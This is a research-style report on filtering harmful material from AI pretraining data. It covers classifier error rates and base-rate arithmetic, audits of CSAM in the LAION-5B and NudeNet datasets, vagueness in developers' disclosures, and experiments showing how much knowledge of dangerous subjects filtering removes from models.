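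OpenAI's 2022 set of 1,680 short texts, which it labeled itself, allows a fairer comparison. On these texts, the prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.80 and HarmFormer 0.73. OpenAI has since tested newer models on the same texts and got 0.80 for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.83 for its policy-based classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard. If both groups scored the texts in the same way, GPT-5 Thinking did no better than a well-prompted GPT-4 Omni, despite being much more capable. One explanation is that many of the remaining errors come from disputable labels, which a more capable classifier can't fix.

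Mendu and colleagues also used the prompted classifier to estimate how much harmful text there is in Common Crawl and in C4 and FineWeb, two corpora that other developers had made by cleaning up Common Crawl. They labelled a million pages from each:

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
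| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The keyword filters behind C4 and FineWeb seem to have removed a good deal of pornography but little other toxic content. The four non-sexual categories add up to about 2.1% of pages in Common Crawl, 1.9% in C4 and 3.4% in FineWeb, though these totals are approximate because a page can fall under more than one category. FineWeb's share may be higher because its quality filters discarded a lot of harmless material, such as shopping sites. All of these percentages come from the classifier's labels, which no person checked at this scale, and they cover only English pages.

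### Images of abuse: the OpenAI model card

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier on 16 November. A model card describes how a model was built and tested and where it falls short. OpenAI's is the first for any CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a developer of free safety tools that was OpenAI's partner at the launch. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers detect uncatalogued abuse images, and their makers have little incentive to publish accuracy figures.

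OpenAI built the classifier to scan images that people upload, not to clean training data. To use it, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The card is still relevant because the training data for image models can contain the same kind of material, and developers have hardly any other published accuracy figures.

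The center gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and testing. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports the results by race. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups. It was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child as an image of a child from another group. A single recall figure for the whole test set would have hidden this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the American racial categories in the model card don't measure physical appearance, and that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better, because their makers publish nothing comparable.

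ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. If someone used it to clean a dataset, the abuse images it missed would disproportionately show the youngest children.

OpenAI also tested the new classifier on real user uploads. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which would almost double precision. The comparison doesn't give either tool's precision, but early users' results give some idea of the new classifier's. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. Bans and confirmed images are different measures, but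 precision would probably differ between the two companies anyway, because the share of abusive images varies by platform.

### What a good score means in a large corpus

Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. These numbers are invented, but such a classifier would be excellent for most kinds of harmful text.

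| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 380,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Truly harmless | 3,996,000 | 395,604,000 | 399,600,000 |
| Total | 4,376,000 | 395,624,000 | 400,000,000 |

The filter flags about 4.4 million documents, but only 380,000 of them are harmful, so its precision is 8.7%. Another 20,000 harmful documents remain in the corpus.

Now test the same classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents. It flags 950 of the first group and 10 of the second. Precision is 950/960, or 99%, and the F1 score is 0.97. On the full corpus the F1 score is 0.16. The only difference is the base rate $b$, which enters the precision along with the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

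$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

When harmful documents are rare, $b$ is tiny and the second term makes up most of the denominator. According to ROOST, the model card for OpenAI's image classifier gives a similar explanation of why precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic.

Low precision is a smaller problem for a developer filtering training data than for a platform. A platform has to review each flagged upload, and reviewing 4.4 million at one a minute would take more than eight years without a break. A developer can delete the flagged documents without reviewing them and lose 1.1% of the data. The 20,000 harmful documents that the classifier missed may matter more, and they are hard to find because they make up about one in 19,800 of the documents that remain. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 60% chance of finding no harmful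 ones.

Small test sets also can't reliably measure very low false positive rates. A classifier that makes one mistake on 300 harmless pages has a measured false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1.2 million documents in this corpus. Measuring a rate of 0.01% with any confidence takes tens of thousands of harmless examples, which have to resemble the documents in the corpus. Synthetic documents may not. The classifier that scored best in Chen and colleagues' tests on synthetic documents later made a poor filter.

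To see how steeply one error rises as the developer moves the threshold to reduce the other, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless documents each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the curves just far enough apart to give the recall and false positive rate above. Other thresholds would then have these results:

| False positive rate | Recall | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents left | Precision |
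|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 40 million | 1,400 | 1% |
| 1% | 95% | 4 million | 20,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 400,000 | 76,000 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 40,000 | 160,000 | 86% |

Going from the second row to the first removes another 18,600 harmful documents, but also 36 million harmless ones, almost 2,000 for each harmful one. That might be worthwhile if the harmful documents are instructions for spreading a virus, but not if they only contain swearing. No threshold brings both columns close to zero. That would take a better classifier, one that moves the two curves further apart. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and the extreme rows depend most on the assumption that they do.

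The same arithmetic applies to the prevalence estimates by Mendu and colleagues. A classifier flags a share $q=r\,b+f(1-b)$ of a corpus, and rearranging gives the true share of harmful pages:

$$b=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

For Common Crawl, the classifier flagged 4.1% of pages ($q$), and its recall on the test set was 0.79. If each toxic label in the test set belongs to a different page, the classifier wrongly flagged about 6% of the other pages. Its false positive rate on the crawl must have been lower, since it flagged only 4.1% of all pages there. Random web pages must therefore be easier to classify than the test pages, though how much easier is unknown. The true toxic share would be 5.2% with no false positives, 4.0% with a false positive rate of 1%, and 1.4% with a rate of 3%. The published 4.1% is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true share could be noticeably higher or much lower.

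### Filters that disagree

The tests described so far rely on labels assumed to be correct. Another way to test filters is to run several on the same text and check whether they flag the same parts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to filtering, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and lists of banned websites. They found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text from the pretraining data of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They then ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents, looking only at text that mentioned a named person.

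The three toxicity classifiers flagged very different numbers of sentences: 459 for Perspective API, 2,155 for profanity-check (previously used for the Pile, an earlier corpus), and 2,649 for the FastText classifier from Dolma. The other two classifiers also flagged most of the sentences Perspective did, with profanity-check flagging 90% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences FastText did. A developer who switched between profanity-check and FastText would remove mostly different text, and could describe both resulting corpora as filtered for toxicity.

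Quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, could not replace the harm filters, because they removed fewer of the sentences the harm filters had flagged than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. A quality filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia's removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of the flagged ones. Another, trained on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

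The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check what users type into a chatbot and what it answers. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) between two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, was 0.60. Meta's Llama-Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. Much of the difference comes from how the guardrails define unsafe content. On sentences that none of the pretraining filters had flagged, two thirds of Llama-Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were about intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were about toxicity and the portrayal of groups. The word list of sexual vocabulary agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard at about 0.50, more than Llama-Guard did.

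The two linguistics students in this audit would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. Those percentages don't measure precision on ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because a sentence can be toxic without being worth removing. The students' reasons also conflicted, so a classifier trained on their answers would have had trouble learning which sentences to remove. They would have removed 41 sentences, including an advert for webcam shows, for treating sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others, including an advert for escorts in Hyderabad, because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

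### Whose text gets removed

A filter's false positives fall more heavily on some kinds of harmless text than others. The best-known case is C4's list of sexual vocabulary, which Dodge and colleagues examined in 2021. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues found that the filtering was associated with a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Stranisci and colleagues write in their summary that it also suppressed non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

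Newer measurements show a similar pattern for women. In the seven-filter test, the sexual word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For women and men from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. The other word list and the three classifiers also removed mentions of women at the highest rates, though the difference was tiny for Perspective API (0.13% against 0.11%). Part of this pattern arises because the filter removed text it was meant to remove. The most common occupation among the Western women it removed was pornographic actor, which isn't among the most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such sentences may do no harm in itself, but argue that it still changes how often women appear in the data and in what roles.

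Classifiers that take context into account also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. Stranisci and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people, while Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. Some results are odd, such as Llama-Guard flagging 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the same Central American sentences. The researchers analysed any region with at least 50 sentences, so a few near-identical spam pages could have produced the 95.9% figure if the Central American group was small.

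Developers can reduce this bias to some extent. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes generating sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was an example of hate if the subject was a demographic group, and of harmless text if it was a random object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds.) OpenAI says only that this reduced the bias "to some degree".

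A classifier with a 1% false positive rate over a whole corpus could still remove a large part of what a small community has written about itself, because that loss would barely change the average. It might also affect a model, even though losing 1% of the corpus evenly would hardly do so.

### The censorship objection

A filter that removes text on one subject can be adapted to remove text on any other. Rathi and Radford's token filter removed medical content, and someone could train it on different examples to remove mentions of a massacre or a banned religious movement. If the classifier follows a written policy, changing the target means editing a paragraph. Such censorship would be harder to notice than a refusal. When a chatbot declines to discuss an event, users can tell there is something to look up, but a model that never learned about the event will give a thin or mistaken answer.

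Some definitions of harm include political judgements. Mendu and colleagues include "political radicalization content" in their toxic category for ideological harm, and one of their examples is a Reddit thread insulting conservatives. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that the pretraining filters had passed. All three guardrails, but none of the four pretraining filters, flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. One of the students warned that removing it would lose a political point of view. Guardrails normally check conversations, but a developer could run one over a corpus.

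The reply is that every pretraining corpus is already a selection. The quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions of each group of people, while none of the harm filters removed more than 4.2%. A developer who wants to suppress a subject, or is under pressure from a government to do so, can use a quality score or a crude list of names and doesn't need safety research. The removed text also stays on the web, where people can read it and a model with a search tool can find it. Without any filter, the model learns from whatever people happened to post, which is not a neutral sample of opinion.

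This works well for a narrow technical target. Anyone can inspect a list of virology terms, and filtering with it should have almost no effect on political speech. It works much less well for a category like ideological harm. Decisions there would be contestable, and they would also be erratic, since the prompted classifier missed 43% of the toxic pages in its own test. Quality filters already give developers this power, and developers mostly use it without telling anyone how.

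Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish each filter word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. Developers could also publish these rates for classifiers, and for text about political parties or religions. Stranisci and colleagues also worry that people could misuse their results to argue against any measures to combat hate speech.

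## Audits of real datasets and developers' disclosures

Auditors look for harmful material in datasets already used to train models, whereas accuracy tests use examples that researchers have picked. The best-documented audits concern illegal images, and the best known of these is the audit of LAION-5B.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of some 5.8 billion web links to images, each paired with a piece of text. It does not include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download them from the sites that host them. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, trained it on parts of the list.

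For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset in four ways. PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes found copies of known abuse images. Nearest-neighbour queries looked for the images most similar to a given one, and classifiers scored images directly; both can also find uncatalogued images. This search produced the 3,226 suspected items. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, was among the organisations that validated 1,008 of them. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Centre describes checking the findings with Project Arachnid, its own system for detecting known abuse images.

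LAION (2024), the non-profit that made the list, had filtered it for abuse material before releasing it. It learned of Thiel's findings from Bloomberg a day before he published them, and complains that Stanford had known for weeks or even months. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To make it, LAION obtained hashes of known abuse images from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity) and Thiel. It compared them with hashes of the images in its own dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. Comparing hashes meant that LAION never had to open a suspect link.

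| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links and announced that the new dataset was "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM". LAION also calls 2,236 an upper bound, reasoning that many of the links were probably dead, and writes that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But both the cleaning claim and the upper bound apply only to known images, meaning those already on somebody's list.

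The table suggests that the lists were incomplete. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 links, so without Thiel's search about half of the 2,236 would have stayed in the dataset. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many abuse images all the searches missed. If no image was on both charities' lists, those lists included 625 of Thiel's 1,714 matches, or 36%. If they also included 36% of all the abuse images in the dataset, the total would be around 3,150, some 900 more than LAION removed. The true number could well be higher, because the searches were not independent. Thiel also used the Canadian centre's information, and an image known to one organisation is more likely to have reached another.

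LAION also used only exact hashes, which miss altered copies. That might be why 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing.

As a further precaution, LAION used the score each entry in the dataset has for how likely its image is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. It removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text, or some 29,000 for each known link. It chose 0.95 because almost all the matches had scored above 0.99 and none below 0.95, although Thiel had sent it hashes for 92 detected images with lower scores. This step may have removed many abuse images that were not on any list, but nobody knows how many. LAION concluded that current filters alone are "not reliable enough to guarantee protection from CSAM" in datasets of this size.

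The size of the cut also kept the 2,236 illegal links hidden among tens of millions of others. Publishing a list of only the illegal links would have given abusers a directory. Instead, anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever the new one lacks. Removing the links does not change models already trained on the data. LAION estimates that about 1,200 of the 2,236 links were dead by December 2023, but the images may still have been online when developers downloaded them.

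### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 images in it, about one in a thousand, that are known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them show victims the Centre describes as identified or known. In LAION-5B, the rate was one suspected image in 1.8 million. The difference isn't surprising, since NudeNet's sources included pornography sites.

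From June 2019 until the centre had the images removed, anyone could download the dataset from the Academic Torrents website. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It examined 50 of these more closely and found that 13 had used the images themselves. Some researchers trying to build content filters had therefore probably been storing illegal files without knowing it.

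The centre combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so there may be more than 680.

### Amazon's reports

Amazon's scans of its own training data in 2025 produced much larger numbers, though they are hard to interpret. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, the company sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. AI-related reports to the center rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, and most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025.

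An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had used an automatic tool to compare the data with hashes of known abuse images, and had removed the flagged content before training. Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. It didn't give the percentage, so nobody outside the company can work out how many abuse images it found.

A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning data, but much less for reports that investigators have to read. Amazon could have deleted everything the tool flagged and reported only the close matches, or had people check the flags first, as it already does for hash matches in its photo storage service. But American companies are legally required to report suspected abuse material, which may have encouraged Amazon to report everything.

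The reports were of little use to child-safety officials. Fallon McNulty, who runs the center's tipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the material had come from or who had shared it, and called them "inactionable". Amazon replied that it doesn't have those details because of how it sources the data. The center told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include even the file in question or its hash, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

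Pfefferkorn also describes how the public misread the totals. The center's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and journalists and the sponsors of a Senate bill took the totals as evidence of huge numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon says that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

Other developers reported far less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans of training data had found suspected material. Meta said it scans too but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it scans and has reported none. In total, the center received "a handful of reports" from companies other than Amazon. It is unclear from the number of reports whether these companies have cleaner data than Amazon, scan fewer images, or use a stricter threshold.

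### Who may look

Auditors can read a sample of documents from a text dataset, but to inspect suspected abuse images they would have to download them, which can be a crime even for research. LAION therefore can't say how many of its 2,236 matches were illegal, or which of the links still worked. It adds that no third party has checked Stanford's figure of 1,008 since its publication.

Anyone who wants to check an image dataset therefore depends on the few organisations that are allowed to handle such material, and on the hash lists they agree to share. LAION urges everyone who builds datasets from the web to work with one of these organisations, and suggests a joint initiative to make the lists available to researchers. Wider access would allow more audits, but abusers with a hash list could find out which of their images the authorities already know about.

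The legal limits also affect what audits find. Auditors who have only hash lists will miss new images, which are more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

### Searching open text corpora

Searching text faces far fewer legal obstacles, and the main difficulty is its volume. Auditors have usually taken samples, such as the million pages per corpus that Mendu and colleagues used to estimate how common toxic pages are. A sample of that size can measure common kinds of harm but will probably miss a passage that occurs on only a few pages in a billion.

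Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for whole corpora. Their program reads the text once and makes an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word and the positions where it occurs. The program can then answer queries from the index without rereading the corpus. The researchers indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that a Swiss project had filtered from FineWeb-2 to train its language model. Indexing the German part took about eight hours.

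A user can search for an exact phrase, several words in any order, or approximate spellings. The researchers searched each index for slurs and other abusive terms from a dictionary. On the German index, phrase searches took less than a tenth of a second on average, and searches that allowed for misspellings took about three and a half seconds.

Someone still has to read the search results, because the number of hits measures how often people mention a claim or an insult, not how many of them endorse it. When the researchers searched an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism", one list of top results began with a parenting site explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. Another began with a page claiming that Japanese data proved the link, and a humorous blog post further down asked the question and answered "No". A search for a German phrase meaning roughly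 "shut your trap" returned a parody encyclopaedia and a mug for sale.

A search is also much better at showing that something is in a corpus than that it isn't. One relevant hit, once someone has read it, shows that the material is there. If there are no hits, the corpus may still contain the same idea in other words, and even a search for the right words can miss them. In one test, the researchers copied text from their Swiss German data and searched for it in the index of the same data. The search missed 0.5% of the 300-word passages and 1.3% of the single words. An auditor could search for thousands of phrases and become more confident with each one, but the list would still include only phrases the auditor had thought of.

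### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't index the pretraining data of GPT-6 or Claude, so they have to rely on what the developers write about it. EU law now requires a public summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no such summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six have since published some. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but have none.

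The summaries are vague about filtering. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. A reader can't tell which of these it used for this model. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google writes that filtering "may involve" removing pornography, violent content and CSAM, but doesn't name the methods. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That sentence does not explain what the classifiers look for, or whether they include the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues developed at the company.

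OpenAI's wording also varies between documents. On its child-safety page, OpenAI writes that it detects and removes CSAM from training data. In the September 2026 card for its newest image models, it writes that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of such material. The measures in the GPT-6 Astra summary are "intended to avoid or remove" illegal content. The first wording sounds like a statement about the data, while the other two describe only an effort, which is all that the evidence from LAION-5B would support.

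In these summaries, neither OpenAI nor Google gives an error rate for its filters or the amount of data they removed. The EU's template doesn't require either figure. Its section on illegal content has one field, for a "general description of measures taken", which a developer can fill in properly without giving any numbers.

The AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark each have a C and a D+. Small open projects do much better, and the Swiss model Apertus has an A and an A+. These grades measure how well a developer has documented its data, so a developer could get an A for an honest and complete description of a very harmful dataset.

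Technical reports go into more detail on other subjects. Reflection AI, an American developer, released its first open model in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company cut its English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, and gives the amount left after each step. The classifier that scored this text for quality had an AUC of 0.949 on a held-out sample of ordinary web pages. The researchers also tested it on hand-picked difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably to check that it did not score them lower because of their subject.

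The same report describes harm filtering in one paragraph. Reflection AI used automated filters to remove "not safe for work" content and some kinds of personal data, but it doesn't report error rates or how much data it removed. It plans to add detection for individual harms. The company clearly knows how to evaluate a classifier. It had a strong reason to evaluate its quality classifier, because a bad quality filter makes the model worse at everything, and its researchers could measure that in their next training run. But missed harmful documents might have no visible effect for a long time.

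NVIDIA is more specific about its method. In a safety card for one of its models, it names the guard model it used to exclude potentially illegal or harmful data, and links to the guard's training data. It built the guard on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Outsiders can at least look at the training examples to see what the guard learned to treat as harmful.

Developers have some reason to withhold details about their filtering. A filter's keyword list could help someone get harmful text past it, and a detailed account of where abuse images turned up could help people find them. But these concerns hardly apply to a filter's recall or the percentage of documents it removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their classifier's threshold, the share of documents it removed, and a sample of the keywords. Regulators are unlikely to uncover what developers don't disclose, since the European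 Commission will not audit the content of training data, according to Mondaq, although it can act on complaints.

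## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

To measure what a filter does to a model, researchers train several models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and amount of data, but filter the data for only some of them. If the filtered and unfiltered models differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the filter is the likely cause.

Researchers compare the models on two domains. The forget domain is what the filter should keep a model from learning, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, and the retain domain is everything the model should still learn. The retain subjects closest to the forget domain are the most informative, because a filter that removes too much hurts the model's knowledge of them first.

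Filtering leaves a smaller corpus, and a model trained on less text might do worse at everything. Chen and colleagues therefore built their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a small part of the filtered data twice. In the last stage of training, they also replaced the removed documents with ones that their keyword list had flagged but their classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

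### How much knowledge a filter removes

Chen and colleagues tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Their unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, scored 33.7%, and the filtered one scored 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

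$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=1-\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.33.$$

Both scores have a margin of ±0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

A model that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest will score $25+75k$ percent. By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered one 7.7%, so the filter removed about a third of an already small share.

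At the chosen threshold, the filtered model did not do significantly worse on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Stricter thresholds lowered performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, the biology questions. This sounds like a lot of knowledge, but they also found that someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they measured how probable the model found each answer by itself, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. The model never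 had the options side by side to compare. These are the results, with guessing at 25% in the first two columns:

| Filter | Harder multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list alone, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list alone, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keyword list and classifier, throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

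Applying Chen and colleagues' formula to the third row gives a reduction of 50% on the multiple-choice questions and 84% when the answers are scored separately. The model, filter and subject are the same in both cases, so a single percentage for "knowledge removed" depends as much on the test as on the filter.

Filtering with the keyword list alone removed more than 8% of all documents, most of them presumably harmless, but lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. Their filtering may have had a larger effect than Chen and colleagues' because they targeted one subject instead of four kinds of weapon, they deliberately removed too much, and their unfiltered model had more knowledge to lose.

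Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in, measured the effect in computing power. Suppose that a model trained on filtered data with an amount of compute $C$ reaches a loss $L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$ on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with some smaller amount $C'$, and the ratio between the two is the slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C'},\qquad\text{where}\quad L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C')=L_{\text{filtered}}(C).$$

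For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the largest model took roughly 870 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range and seems to come from extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models beyond those in the comparison. The slowdown is certainly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

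The models trained on filtered data, even the one with document filtering, also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so a slowdown of 30 may be enough to fail an exam. The difference between the two methods was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. With token filtering, the answers were correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, according to the language model that graded them. One of these answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

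### When the labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues built six labelling methods. The prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.96, but adding it as a second step made their filter slightly worse than no filter. The small fine-tuned model, which had an F1 of 0.94, worked better on its own.

Their explanation is that real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents. The test probably also favoured the winner, because versions of the same model had written those documents, and a model may be easily able to sort its own text.

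The order of the steps could matter too. If Claude only reviewed documents that the small model had flagged, as the second step does in *Deep Ignorance*, it could restore documents but not remove more. That would explain a weaker filter, but not one that was worse than no filter. The remaining difference was small and may be noise. The list of weapons-related names could flag documents that the small model had passed. Adding it brought no consistent improvement either, perhaps because the small model had already flagged most of the documents that the list would catch.

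Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models on the resulting data. The unaltered classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Small increases above that rate made the filter much less effective, but further increases had progressively smaller effects.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to lower the threshold until the filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. Losing that data makes the model somewhat worse in every area, and the developer has to spend more on training to compensate. This may be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of compute and a poor classifier.

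Missing labels can do even more damage. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one experiment they labelled only half of the data, and the filter treated everything without a label as harmless. The resulting models were as good at the subjects they should not have learned as an unfiltered model was 85% of the way through its training. A recall of 50% is not unrealistically low, since HarmFormer, the small classifier for toxic web pages, may find only about 64% of them.

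Roland and colleagues offer an alternative that works better when labels are missing. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and direct much of what the model learns from labelled text on that subject into its module. The developer can then switch the module off. With half the labels missing, the figure of 85% fell to 60%. The researchers suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, the model also tends to store there what it learns from unlabelled text on the same subject.

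### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew steadily with model size. Roland and colleagues independently found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models are still learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text, so removing one subject affects them little. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, and more of its further progress on a subject comes from facts specific to that subject, which a filter can withhold.

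The pattern also holds outside human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions, trained protein language models. These models learn by predicting hidden parts of sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them to design proteins and estimate the effects of mutations. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

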